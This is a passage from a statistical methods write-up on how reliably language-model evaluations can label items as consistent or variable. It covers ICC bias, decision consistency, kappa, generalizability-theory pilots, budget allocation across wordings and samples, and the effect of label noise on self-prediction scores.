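The reported ICC falls by 0.087 between 2 and 64 trials, but the corrected ICC falls by only 0.015. The same calculation predicts the two-trial value to within about 0.01 for five of the six combinations of model and level. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where the calculation predicts 0.48 from the bias alone and the reported value is 0.428. That level has only 26 questions, and GPT-4o answered 6.6 percent of them correctly, so two trials per question would produce about three correct answers, which is too few for a stable estimate.

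Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the fall to "regression to the mean", and they correctly note that few trials lead to an overestimate of the between-question variance. But the subtraction removes this overestimate whenever there are at least two trials, so their figures of 8 to 32 trials mainly reflect how many trials it takes for the bias to fade. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three trials can give a rough ICC with the corrected estimator. At 64 trials, the correction only lowers the Level 3 ICC from 0.304 to about 0.296, and a reliability of 0.8 still requires ten samples.

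The study also treats a low ICC as a sign of unpredictable behavior, although it notes that questions of similar difficulty can also produce one. The second explanation fits GPT-4o better on Level 3. Its within-question variance was about 0.043 there and 0.078 on Level 1, so two trials of the same question would have the same outcome about 91 percent of the time on Level 3 and 84 percent on Level 1. GPT-4o was more repeatable on the hard Level 3 questions because it nearly always failed them. Its ICC was low because its success rate hardly varied between questions.

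To judge whether an agent is consistent, researchers should therefore use the within-question variance or the pairwise agreement rather than the ICC, which measures how well one trial distinguishes the items.

### Agreement between two sets of labels

A high ICC doesn't guarantee that repeated measurements will match. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) had models mark 291 exam criteria five times each. InternVL3 had an ICC of 0.874 but an exact repeatability of only 49.8 percent. Pixtral had a higher ICC than Qwen2.5-VL (0.862 against 0.790) but lower exact repeatability (36.4 percent against 41.9 percent). Small changes in a mark hardly affect the ICC when marks vary widely between criteria, but any change counts against exact repeatability.

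A small change in a measured rate can move an item across the threshold and change its consistency label. Pass/fail exams have a similar problem, and the literature on them has two measures for it. *Decision consistency* is the share of people who would get the same result on an equivalent test. *Decision accuracy* is the share whose result matches the one their true score would give them. *Procedures for Computing Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices with Multiple Categories* (Lee, Hanson and Brennan, 2000) defines both for any number of categories and describes accuracy as closer to validity.

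To apply these measures to a model, treat each item as a person taking an exam and each sample as one exam question. If an item has probability c of receiving the label "consistent", two independent sets of samples give it the same label with probability

c² + (1 − c)²

The label is correct with probability c if the item is truly consistent and 1 − c if it is truly variable. The results for the invented study, with ten samples and the nine-in-ten rule, are as follows.

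| Requests | Behavior rate | Labeled "consistent" | Same label from a second set | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| 60 | 0.80 | 38% | 53% | 62% |
| 40 | 0.05 | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| All 200 | | 75% | 75% | 83% |

If the researchers repeated the whole study, about 50 of the 200 labels would change, even though only 35 were wrong the first time. Consistency is lower than accuracy here because a label can change if either study gets it wrong.

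Repeatable labels can still be wrong, so agreement between two small sets of samples is not evidence that either is accurate. An item with a true rate of 0.89 is variable under a threshold of 0.90, but ten samples would label it "consistent" about 70 percent of the time. Two sets of samples would agree on 58 percent of such items, although only 30 percent of the labels would be right.

### Correcting for chance agreement

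Some agreement would occur even if the labels had nothing to do with the items. In the invented study, 75 percent of labels are "consistent", so two sets of labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63 percent of requests. Cohen's kappa, which Larsen used to compare two graders, removes this part:

κ = (0.749 − 0.627) / (1 − 0.627) = 0.33

When two sets of labels have the same expected proportions, kappa also equals the correlation between them, so the labels, treated as a two-valued variable, have a reliability of 0.33. The refusal rates from the same responses have a higher reliability, 0.94, because they also reflect whether the model refuses or complies.

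More samples improve the labels slowly at first.

| Samples per request | Reliability of refusal rates | Decision consistency | Decision accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 75% | 83% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 80% | 89% | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 92% | 96% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 98% | 99% | 0.95 |

A researcher who stopped at ten samples because the refusal rates were reliable would have labels that barely agree beyond chance. A study that uses the labels needs to measure the reliability of the labels themselves.

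*A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates* (Wolkowitz and Smith, 2024) gives an example in which kappa is much lower than raw agreement. Of 100 people who take an exam twice, 90 pass both times, five fail both times and five get different results. The agreement is 95 percent, but kappa is only 0.64, because so many people pass that chance alone would produce 86 percent agreement. Wolkowitz and Smith consider this a reason why licensing exams rarely use kappa for decision consistency.

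That objection makes sense for an exam, where the main concern is how many people would get a different result, but it is weaker for a self-prediction test. The model is supposed to predict which items vary, and if nearly every item has the same label, high agreement is weak evidence that the labels can distinguish those items from the rest. It is best to report raw agreement and kappa together with the share of items that have each label.

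The two sets of requests from the beta-binomial example show how much these measures can differ. Each request has ten samples and is labeled by the nine-in-ten rule.

| Measure | Mostly extreme rates (a = b = 0.5) | Rates near the middle (a = b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the rates | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Truly consistent requests | 41% | 0.2% |
| Requests labeled "consistent" | 54% | 10% |
| Decision accuracy | 82% | 90% |
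| Decision consistency | 79% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The second set has less reliable rates but more accurate labels, because almost every request is variable and far from the threshold. However, nearly all of its "consistent" labels are wrong, and a researcher who labeled every request "variable" without running the model would be right 99.8 percent of the time. The second set looks better on accuracy alone, but its kappa is low because its labels contain very little information about which requests differ.

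### Estimating agreement from a single set of samples

Exam researchers usually have only one result per person, since people remember a test they have already taken. In 1976, Huynh and Subkoviak each published a method for estimating decision consistency from a single test in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. Huynh assumed that true scores follow a beta distribution, fitted this distribution to the observed scores and calculated how often two tests would agree. He added standard errors and minimum sample sizes in *Statistical Inference for two Reliability Indices in Mastery Testing* (1979). Subkoviak estimated each person's true score, calculated the chance that this person would get the same result twice, and averaged these chances over everyone.

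Livingston and Lewis extended the approach to tests with essays, weighted parts or partial credit in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores* (1995). They first calculate an "effective test length", the number of equally difficult right-or-wrong questions that would measure as precisely as the test does. They then fit a four-parameter beta distribution, in which two parameters set the lowest and highest possible true scores. In an earlier report on the method, *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (1993), their estimates of both measures were within one percentage point of the actual values in most cases.

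These methods suit language models better than they suit exams in one respect. They rely on the binomial distribution, which requires the same chance of success on every question. Wolkowitz and Smith point out that real exams violate this requirement because some questions are harder than others. Independent samples of one wording under fixed conditions meet it, so the effective test length is the number of samples and the researcher doesn't need to estimate it.

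The true rates still have to be estimated. Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes*, tested Subkoviak's method on a 20-question exam with true scores from a beta distribution with a = b = 4. With a passing score of 12, the true decision consistency was 0.775 and kappa was 0.514. Using each person's observed score as the true score overestimated both, at 0.802 and 0.581, because observed scores are more spread out than true scores and so tend to lie further from the passing score. Pulling each score toward the average in proportion to the test's unreliability, as Subkoviak also suggested, overcorrected to 0.749 and 0.445.

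Brennan and Lee's solution is to pull the scores in by less:

estimated true rate = (1 − √R) × average rate + √R × measured rate

Here R is the reliability. This gives the estimated rates the same variance as the true rates, and in their example it brought the estimates to 0.776 and 0.515.

The invented study is a harder test, since its true rates take only three values. Its actual decision consistency is 75 percent, but Subkoviak's method with the measured rates would give about 80 percent, and Brennan and Lee's adjustment would lower this only to 78. The adjustment pulls rates toward the overall average of 0.725, but the requests that cause most of the inconsistency have rates of 0.80, already close to that average. Fitting a beta distribution does worse, giving a decision consistency of 85 percent and a kappa of 0.65, about twice the true kappa. The distribution with the right mean and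 variance has a = 0.50 and b = 0.19, which puts far too many requests at almost exactly 0 or 1.

Wilcox, in *A Cautionary Note on Estimating the Reliability of a Mastery Test*, used real exam data to warn that the beta-binomial model can fit poorly, which can seriously distort the reliability estimate, and that it can produce impossible parameter values. Researchers should at least compare the number of items at each count, from 0 to n refusals, with the number the fitted distribution predicts. In the invented study, the model would predict that about 96 requests are refused all ten times, but the expected number is only 66.

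Unlike a person retaking an exam, a language model in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can take a second set of ten samples for every item and count how many labels match the first set. In the invented study, they would expect about 150 of the 200 labels to match, and the count would usually fall between 138 and 162. This method needs no assumption about the distribution of rates. The researchers can also combine both sets to produce better final labels, but the measured agreement would describe labels from ten samples, so it would understate the agreement of labels from all 20.

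Decision accuracy is harder to measure directly because it requires the true label. One approach is to choose a random subset of items, run each a few hundred more times, and compare the original labels with those from the new runs. The new labels must not use the original samples, or the comparison will overstate accuracy, as it did in Larsen's test. Some items will be too close to the threshold to label reliably even with several hundred runs, and the researchers should report how many.

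## Testing several wordings and dividing the budget

Labels can repeat almost perfectly and still depend on the researcher's wording. Taking more samples with the same wording won't reveal this dependence. In generalizability theory, researchers measure it with a pilot called a *G study*, in which they vary the wording and estimate how much each condition of measurement adds to the variance. They then use the estimates in a *D study* (decision study), a calculation that predicts the reliability of other designs before anyone runs them.

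### Items, wordings and samples

Suppose researchers put every request to a model in the same few wordings, such as "How do I …?" and "Explain how to …", and run each combination several times. Items and wordings are then *crossed*, because every item appears in every wording. The samples are *nested* in the combinations, because each sample belongs to only one of them. With a refusal coded as 1 and compliance as 0, the result of sample s for item i in wording j is

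Yᵢⱼₛ = μ + aᵢ + wⱼ + (aw)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₛ

Here μ is the average refusal rate over all items and wordings. Each of the other four terms has its own variance, called a *variance component*. The last column gives the values for an invented example.

| Component | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V_I (items) | differences between items' refusal rates, averaged over all acceptable wordings | 0.10 |
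| V_W (wordings) | the effect of a wording on all items alike | 0.01 |
| V_IW (item by wording) | the extra effect of a wording on one particular item | 0.04 |
| V_S (samples) | chance differences between runs of one item in one wording | 0.08 |

The components add up to 0.23. For results coded 0 or 1, this total must equal μ(1 − μ), so the average refusal rate here is about 0.64.

Researchers sometimes write separate paraphrases for each item instead of using shared templates. The wordings are then nested in the items, so the pilot can estimate only one wording component, which combines V_W and V_IW (0.05 in the example).

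### Ranking items and comparing them with a threshold

Some researchers only want to know which requests the model refuses more often than others. A wording that raises the refusal rate of every request by 10 percentage points doesn't change their order, so V_W doesn't count as error. With k wordings and n samples of each, the reliability of the ranking is the *generalizability coefficient*:

G = V_I / (V_I + V_IW/k + V_S/(kn))

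A threshold label compares each item with a fixed number, so a shift in every item's rate matters. If a wording raises a request's refusal rate from 0.85 to 0.95, the request changes from "variable" to "consistent" under a threshold of 0.90, even if its rank stays the same. Labels therefore need a stricter coefficient, the *index of dependability*, which counts V_W as error:

Φ = V_I / (V_I + V_W/k + V_IW/k + V_S/(kn))

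Messing makes the same distinction between leaderboards, which only rank models, and safety grades, which compare each model with a standard. The distinction also applies to self-prediction tests. G is the relevant coefficient if the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, while Φ is the relevant one if the score is the share of matching labels or the average absolute error.

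### Running the pilot

A G study for consistency labels has five steps:

1. Write at least three wordings that ask the same thing in the same format, and include the original wording if there is one.
2. Choose at least 30 items at random from the pool that the final study will use, and put each one to the model in every wording.
3. Take at least two fresh samples of every combination, and preferably five.
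4. Calculate the four mean squares in the table below.
5. Set each mean square equal to its expected value and solve for the components.

The item and sample numbers follow Messing, who recommends at least 30 items, three wordings of each and five samples per wording, or 450 runs, for usable estimates. A smaller pilot with two wordings and three samples takes about 180 runs and can identify the largest component. A language model wrote Messing's own wordings, and he warns that such paraphrases may be more alike than sentences written by different people. A pilot that uses them will probably underestimate the effect of wording.

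Suppose the pilot has 40 items (N), three wordings (k) and five samples (n) of each combination of item and wording, which makes 600 runs. In the table, p̂ is the measured refusal rate for one combination.

| Mean square | Calculation | Expected value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | average of p̂(1 − p̂) × n/(n − 1) over all combinations | V_S | 0.08 |
| Item by wording | n × sum of squared residuals / ((N − 1)(k − 1)) | V_S + nV_IW | 0.28 |
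| Items | kn × variance of the item averages | V_S + nV_IW + knV_I | 1.78 |
| Wordings | Nn × variance of the wording averages | V_S + nV_IW + NnV_W | 2.28 |

The residual for a combination is p̂ minus the item's average minus the wording's average plus the overall average. It measures how far p̂ is from the value expected if the effects of the item and the wording simply added together.

The components follow by subtraction. V_S is 0.08, V_IW is (0.28 − 0.08)/5 = 0.04, V_I is (1.78 − 0.28)/15 = 0.10, and V_W is (2.28 − 0.28)/200 = 0.01. Subtraction can give a negative estimate when the true component is close to zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual practice of setting such estimates to zero.

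The calculation needs at least two samples per combination because a single sample gives a rate of either 0 or 1. If the model refuses one wording and answers another, the researcher can't tell whether the wording caused the difference or the model's answers would have varied anyway. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains that without replication, the interaction and the sampling noise merge into one term. Gondil's consistency figures for refusals have this limitation.

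Pilots estimate some components much better than others. If the effects are roughly normal, the 95 percent interval for V_IW in this example runs from about 0.026 to 0.063. The interval for V_W is much wider because three wordings provide only two independent comparisons. It runs from 0.002 to beyond 0.25, the largest variance a rate can have. Messing found in simulations that three wordings keep the bias of this estimate below 4 percent, but low bias only means that the errors cancel out over many pilots, so a single pilot can still be far off. A researcher who mainly needs Φ should use more wordings in the pilot, even if that means fewer samples of each.

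*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how imprecise a very small G study can be. It compared five models on four safety benchmarks with four types of scaffold (the software around a model) and estimated a coefficient of 0.25 for differences between models. The 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.88, or from useless to very good. According to *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), earlier work by Urbano and colleagues found that D study predictions depend heavily on the sample used to make them.

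The pilot should also use the model that the final study will test. When Messing simulated pilots on a low-noise model and applied the results to a noisier one, the predictions were off by 55 to 59 percent. In the opposite direction, they were off by 127 to 154 percent. The advice about what to add first was wrong in only 9 to 13 percent of cases.

### Choosing the number of wordings

The researchers can now compare designs that all cost 30 runs per item.

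| Wordings × samples of each | G (ranking) | Φ (absolute level) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 30 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 2 × 15 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 3 × 10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 6 × 5 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 30 × 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For one wording with 30 samples, G is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.08/30), or 0.70. Even unlimited samples would raise it only to 0.10/0.14, or 0.71, because the 0.04 from the item-by-wording interaction would remain. Splitting the same 30 samples evenly across six wordings divides that 0.04 by six and raises G to 0.91.

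Spreading the runs over more wordings doesn't increase the sampling noise, because the formula divides V_S by the total number of runs, which is 30 in every row. It divides V_IW only by the number of wordings. Real data can show the same pattern. *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Žatuchin, 2026) studied whether language models recommend a given brand and separated the effects of repeated sampling, paraphrase, model and language. According to *GYROval* (2026), the study's fitted model predicted that going from 1 to 20 samples would raise the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

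The formula for G can also be solved for the number of wordings needed to reach a target R:

k = R/(1 − R) × (V_IW + V_S/n) / V_I

To reach a target of 0.90, the example requires six wordings with five samples each (30 runs), eight with two each (16 runs), or eleven with one each (11 runs).

One sample of each wording looks like the best choice, but it has two drawbacks. The formula treats new wordings as free, although someone has to write each one and check that it still asks the same thing about every item. If an extra wording costs as much as c runs, the most efficient number of samples per wording is

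n = √(c × V_S/V_IW)

With c = 10, this gives √20, about 4.5. Six wordings with five samples each then use the equivalent of 90 runs per item. Eight wordings with one sample each would use 88 but reach a G of only 0.87. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* credits Bodoff and Li with deriving cost-based rules of this kind from generalizability theory.

One sample per wording also can't distinguish a model whose response depends entirely on the wording from one that varies within every wording. With 30 wordings and one sample of each, both could produce a 15-15 split. With six wordings and five samples of each, the first model's five responses to each wording would all match, which would almost never happen with the second model. A researcher therefore needs several samples per wording to apply the label "depends on the wording".

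If the label only has to cover one exact sentence, all 30 runs should use that sentence instead. The 0.04 then counts as a real difference between items, and the coefficient is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08/30), or 0.98.

### From reliable rates to reliable labels

A Φ of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90 percent of the labels are right. In the design with six wordings and five samples of each, the error variance of an item's rate is 0.01/6 + 0.04/6 + 0.08/30, or 0.011. The typical error is the square root of that, about 10 percentage points. Items with rates near 0 or 1 usually have smaller errors, but many items between 0.80 and 0.95 could still land on the wrong side of a 0.90 threshold. With 30 samples of one wording, the typical error is 23 percentage points.

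Variance components can't predict the number of wrong labels, because that number depends on how many items are close to the threshold. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) makes this point about labels that mark training problems as too difficult for a model. A calculation that assumes every problem has the same success rate can reproduce the number of flagged problems, but it can't predict whether a second evaluation would flag the same ones.

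Researchers can check the labels by dividing the six wordings into two groups of three, labeling every item once with each group, and counting how many items get the same label both times. This shows whether the labels stay the same when the wording changes, which a second set of samples with the old wordings can't show. The two groups will usually agree less often than two sets of six wordings would. Items whose labels differ are also worth examining, because one of the wordings may have changed the question.

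### When temperature is part of the design

Most labels describe a product that runs at one temperature. For these labels, the researcher can sample only at that temperature and leave temperature out of the statistical model. Any unusual behavior an item shows at that temperature is part of its real behavior rate.

Temperature becomes a facet when the label must cover several temperatures. Suppose a chatbot has a "precise" mode at 0.3 and a "creative" mode at 1. Researchers can run every item in both modes and either average the results or assign two labels. Because the two modes are the only ones of interest, the facet is fixed and the choice of temperatures adds no error. If users can set any temperature through an API, researchers could draw several temperatures from the range that people use. The formula for G then needs an extra error term, the item-by-temperature component divided by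 the number of temperatures, and terms for any other interactions that involve temperature.

Messing always treats temperature as fixed because low and high settings produce such different behavior. But a label for an API with an adjustable temperature has to reflect the settings people choose.

Variance components estimated at one temperature don't apply at another. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, "yes" or "no", and at temperature 1 it says "yes" 60 percent of the time in one wording and 40 percent in another. The average variance between samples is 0.24, and the variance between the two wordings is 0.01. At temperature zero, the model always says "yes" in the first wording and "no" in the second, so the variance between samples falls to zero and the variance between wordings rises to 0.25. A researcher who tested only one wording at temperature zero would call the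 item perfectly consistent, even though the answer depends entirely on the wording.

### How large wording effects are

Published estimates of the effect of wording range from almost nothing to more than a third of total variance. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies changed and measured different things.

Messing's total evaluation error study (April 2026) found small effects from rewording the grader's instructions. Its safety test used 141 items from 12 hazard categories, five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures, three grading models and eight repeats, or 50,760 runs in all. Disagreements between graders accounted for 44 percent of the variance in single ratings, repeats for 28 percent, and the item-by-wording interaction for only 4 percent. The graded responses stayed the same throughout, so the 4 percent doesn't measure how often a model would refuse one wording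 of a request and answer another.

Messing's other main test did reword the questions put to the models. It used three models and 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge. Differences between questions within a subject made up 43 percent of the variance, differences in which questions each model could answer made up 21 percent, and repeats made up 20 percent. The main effect of wording was below 1 percent, so wording has little effect on estimates of average accuracy. Labels for single items, however, also depend on the interaction between item and wording. That interaction and all remaining sources together made up about 15 percent of the variance.

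Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) found larger effects on averages in *ReliableEval*. They tested five models on the question sets MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, varying each prompt while preserving its meaning. Besides paraphrasing, the variations could include different answer labels, extra whitespace or different worked examples. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could pick a version of the prompts to support a particular ranking.

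Lior and colleagues also give a method for choosing the number of prompt variations. Researchers first run a reference model on 100 random variations of the benchmark. They then find the smallest number of variations whose mean and variance fall within 0.01 of the values for all 100 at least 90 percent of the time. This number differed between models and benchmarks. A small Llama model needed at least as many variations as a larger one, so researchers may be able to save compute by using a small model as the reference.

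The recipe tends to give too low a number because each subset comes from the same 100 variations that define the correct answer. Larsen's test of refusals has the same problem.

The recipe can also make chance variation look like an effect of wording. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions with an average sampling variance of 0.10 per question. Its average score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points even if wording had no effect, and the mean alone would need about 14 runs to meet the 0.01 standard. The recipe therefore estimates how many runs an average needs, but doesn't show how many wordings a label needs.

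The largest estimate comes from Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and taking 100 samples for each pairing of model and prompt. Prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in how original the ideas were, the choice of model 41 percent, and repeated sampling 11 percent. For the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4 percent of the variance and repeated sampling 34 percent.

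Only four of those prompts were minor rewordings of the baseline, with changes such as different phrasing, a new order or spelling errors. Five others added new instructions or examples. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Haase and colleagues found that the minor variations scored about the same as the baseline on originality, while several of the new strategies scored higher. The 36 percent therefore mostly reflects different instructions. One of the minor variations also changed the task slightly by banning titles and colons, which reduced the number of ideas. The study used only one object, so it couldn't measure whether wording affects some items more than others.

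Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, also varied prompting strategies instead of phrasing. They had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the students learned. Model and prompting strategy together accounted for only 15 percent of the variance in the error. So even large changes to a prompt can matter little when most of the error is common to all the models.

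Percentages are also hard to compare across studies because they depend on the choice of items and the scale. In the worked example, V_IW is 17 percent of the total. If the researchers kept only items with similar refusal rates and V_I fell from 0.10 to 0.02, the same V_IW of 0.04 would make up 27 percent, although the wordings would affect each item as much as before. When Messing analyzed the safety ratings in log-odds instead of probabilities, the share due to disagreements between graders about particular items rose from 44 to 87 percent. Studies should report the components as well as the percentages.

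None of these studies provides a V_IW that researchers could use for refusals. Until someone measures it for a similar model and set of requests, the only safe way to estimate it is to run a pilot. If the pilot includes several graders, researchers can use the same formulas to check whether adding a grader would help more than adding a wording. That seems likely when responses are hard to classify.

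### More items or more repeats

How to divide a budget depends on whether researchers want a benchmark average or a label for each item. Studies of benchmarks often recommend many items and few repeats, because differences between items are a source of error in the average, which would change with another set of items. Researchers who label individual items need repeats, since those differences are what they want to measure.

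Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the error from the choice of questions "data noise" and the error from repeated answers "prediction noise". For a single fixed wording, the variance of the average over N items with n samples each is

(V_I + V_IW)/N + V_S/(Nn)

The table applies this to 2,000 runs with the components from the worked example.

| Items × samples | Standard error of the average rate | Typical error of one item's rate |
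|---|---|---|
| 2,000 × 1 | 0.010 | 0.28 |
| 200 × 10 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| 20 × 100 | 0.084 | 0.03 |

The design that best estimates the average gives the least accurate estimates for individual items. With 200 items, cutting the samples per item from ten to one would reduce the total number of samples by 90 percent and raise the standard error of the average only from 0.027 to 0.033, but it would triple the typical error for an individual item.

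Messing's safety test shows the same contrast. Differences between repeats accounted for 28 percent of the variance in single ratings, but five more repeats would have improved the average by less than 0.1 percent. A design with three wordings, three graders and no repeats halved the standard error of a design with one wording and one grader, using nine times as many ratings. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, used 120 times as many ratings as the single-wording design but reduced the error by only another 3 percent.

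Adding items also has a limit, because V_W doesn't shrink if every item uses the same wording. In the example, using a single wording adds an error of about 0.10 to the average refusal rate, whether the researchers test 20 items or 20,000. Messing simulated studies that ignored the effects of wording, grader and temperature. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true average in 45 percent of cases with 20 items but only 5 percent with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed without becoming more accurate. In the MMLU test, Messing's method spent the budget on new questions first and on new wordings once the 200 questions ran out. It had about half the error of a standard single-prompt evaluation at the same cost.

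For labels, it makes more sense to choose the number of runs per item first and then test as many items as the budget allows. In the worked example, 6,000 runs would cover 200 items with six wordings and five samples per wording, or 1,000 items with six wordings and one sample per wording. With the second option, G would fall from 0.91 to 0.83, and the labels could no longer separate wording effects from chance.

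Nowak gives a third piece of advice, which is to make the number of items and the number of repeats roughly equal. His target is a model's average inconsistency over a set of items, where an item's inconsistency is one minus its mode share. He proves that the expected squared error with m items and n samples each is at most

1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

The first term comes from the choice of items, and the second comes from the upward bias in the measured mode shares. Adding items doesn't remove this bias. For 2,000 runs, the first two terms together are smallest with about 28 items and 71 samples per item.

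This allocation protects against the worst case, in which the responses to every item are almost evenly divided and the bias is largest. For most sets of items, it uses too many repeats. Suppose researchers draw items from a large pool in which 70 percent have a mode share of 0.95 and 30 percent have 0.80, as in the invented study. With 28 items and 71 samples each, the standard error of the average mode share is about 0.015. With 200 items and ten samples each, it is 0.008, and the bias is below 0.001. But 2,000 items with one sample each would be useless, because the average would always be 1.00 instead of 0.905.

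Other measures that depend on the spread of responses within an item also need repeats. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best split between items and repeats for one such measure. More items reduce the error from differences between items, and more repeats reduce a part of the noise that shrinks with the square of the number of repeats. The best split lies between many items with few repeats and few items with many repeats. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which studies ratings by many annotators, found that some measures sensitive to the distribution of ratings could detect differences with only 1,000 ratings in total, but needed 40 to 100 ratings per item.

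Researchers who only need a model's average consistency can avoid most of these repeats by measuring pairwise agreement. The share of matching pairs among an item's samples is an unbiased estimate of its pairwise agreement, even with only two samples. A budget of 2,000 runs could therefore cover 1,000 items with two samples each. This would give a sound estimate of how often two users with the same request get the same treatment, but researchers would learn almost nothing about which individual items are consistent.

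## How errors in the labels change self-prediction scores

If a model correctly predicts that its answers to a request will vary, but the samples used to make the label all happen to agree, the prediction is counted as wrong. Label errors like this usually lower a self-prediction score, but some raise it, and some give the worse of two predictors the higher score. The effect depends on the type of score and on which items are mislabeled.

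### Accuracy with random errors

Let A be the share of items on which the predictions match the true labels, and suppose every label has the same probability e of being wrong. A correct prediction still scores a point with probability 1 − e. A wrong prediction scores one with probability e, because with only two labels, a wrong prediction always matches a wrong label. The observed accuracy is therefore

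A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + A(1 − 2e)

At a label error rate of e = 0.10, predictors with true accuracies of 80 and 70 percent score 74 and 66 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8, which is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. A perfect predictor scores 90 percent, and one that guesses at random still scores 50. Because label errors move scores toward 50 percent, a predictor that is usually wrong scores above its true accuracy.

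In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) give the formula for any number of labels c, with a shrinking factor of 1 − ce/(c − 1). They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with 36 percent of the labels changed at random, and its accuracy on noisy labels followed the formula almost exactly throughout training. With three labels, such as "consistently refuses", "consistently complies" and "variable", the factor at e = 0.10 is 0.85. The gap shrinks less than with two labels, but both scores are slightly lower because wrong predictions match wrong labels less often.

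A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If the label error rate is e, detecting the gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many items, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10 percent and 2.8 times at 20 percent.

### Correlations

When researchers correlate predicted rates with measured rates, random error in either one pulls the correlation toward zero. This is called attenuation, and Spearman's formula, known since 1904, gives its size:

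observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_P × R_B)

R_B is the reliability of the measured behavior, and R_P is the reliability of the predictions, which can also change when researchers repeat a question. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, illustrate the formula with two quantities that have a true correlation of 0.8. If the error variance of each is three-quarters of its true variance, both have a reliability of 1/1.75, or 0.57, and the expected correlation falls to 0.46.

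In the invented study of 200 requests, ten samples per request gave a reliability of 0.94 for refusal rates but only 0.37 for mode shares. The table shows the correlation the study would measure in each case if the true correlation were 0.80.

| Reliability of the predictions | Correlation with refusal rates | Correlation with mode shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

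The model predicts how often it refuses and how consistent it is equally well, but a reader of these results might conclude that it predicts the first well and the second poorly.

Testing more items doesn't reduce the bias, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out. It only makes the estimate of the wrong value more precise. Taking more samples per item does reduce the bias. With 50 samples per request, the reliability of the mode shares would rise to 0.74, and the measured correlation would be 0.69 if predictions were perfectly repeatable.

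The *noise ceiling* is the score that a perfect predictor would be expected to get. For a correlation with measured rates, it is √R_B, which is 0.97 for the refusal rates and 0.61 for the mode shares. The "consistent" and "variable" labels from the same responses have a reliability of 0.33, so a perfect predictor's answers would correlate with them at 0.57.

The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to the predictions. Sampling error in a refusal rate meets this condition if the predictions come from a separate context, because the error averages to zero for every item.

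### One-sided label errors

Under a unanimity rule, nearly all label errors are variable items labeled as consistent. A model whose answers to an item vary can easily give the same answer in every sample, but sampling alone can never make an item look variable if the model always answers it the same way.

Suppose 100 items always give one answer and another 100 have a mode share of 0.8. Researchers take five samples of each item and label it "consistent" if all five agree. All five will agree on about 33 percent of the variable items (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵), so they label 133 items "consistent" and 67 "variable". A perfect self-predictor scores 84 percent because 33 of the 200 labels are wrong.

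Label errors affect precision and recall in different ways. *Precision* is the share of a predictor's "variable" answers that match the labels, and *recall* is the share of items labeled "variable" that the predictor also calls "variable". Both can also be calculated for "consistent". The table compares a perfect predictor with one that is right on 80 percent of the items in each class.

| Measure | Perfect predictor, true | Perfect predictor, observed | 80% predictor, true | 80% predictor, observed |
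|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 84% | 80% | 70% |
| Precision for "variable" | 100% | 67% | 80% | 54% |
| Recall for "variable" | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision for "consistent" | 100% | 100% | 80% | 87% |
| Recall for "consistent" | 100% | 75% | 80% | 65% |

Recall for "variable" stays correct because every item with that label really is variable. Precision for "variable" drops because the predictor also identifies variable items that the samples missed, and the study counts these as false alarms. Precision for "consistent" can rise, since some of the predictor's mistakes match mistakes in the labels.

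The noise also raises the majority-class baseline, the score of a predictor that always gives the more common label. Always answering "consistent" is correct for 50 percent of the items but matches 66 percent of these labels. The perfect predictor's lead over this baseline falls from 50 points to 17, and the 80 percent predictor's from 30 points to 4. A 4-point lead could easily be mistaken for a lack of self-knowledge.

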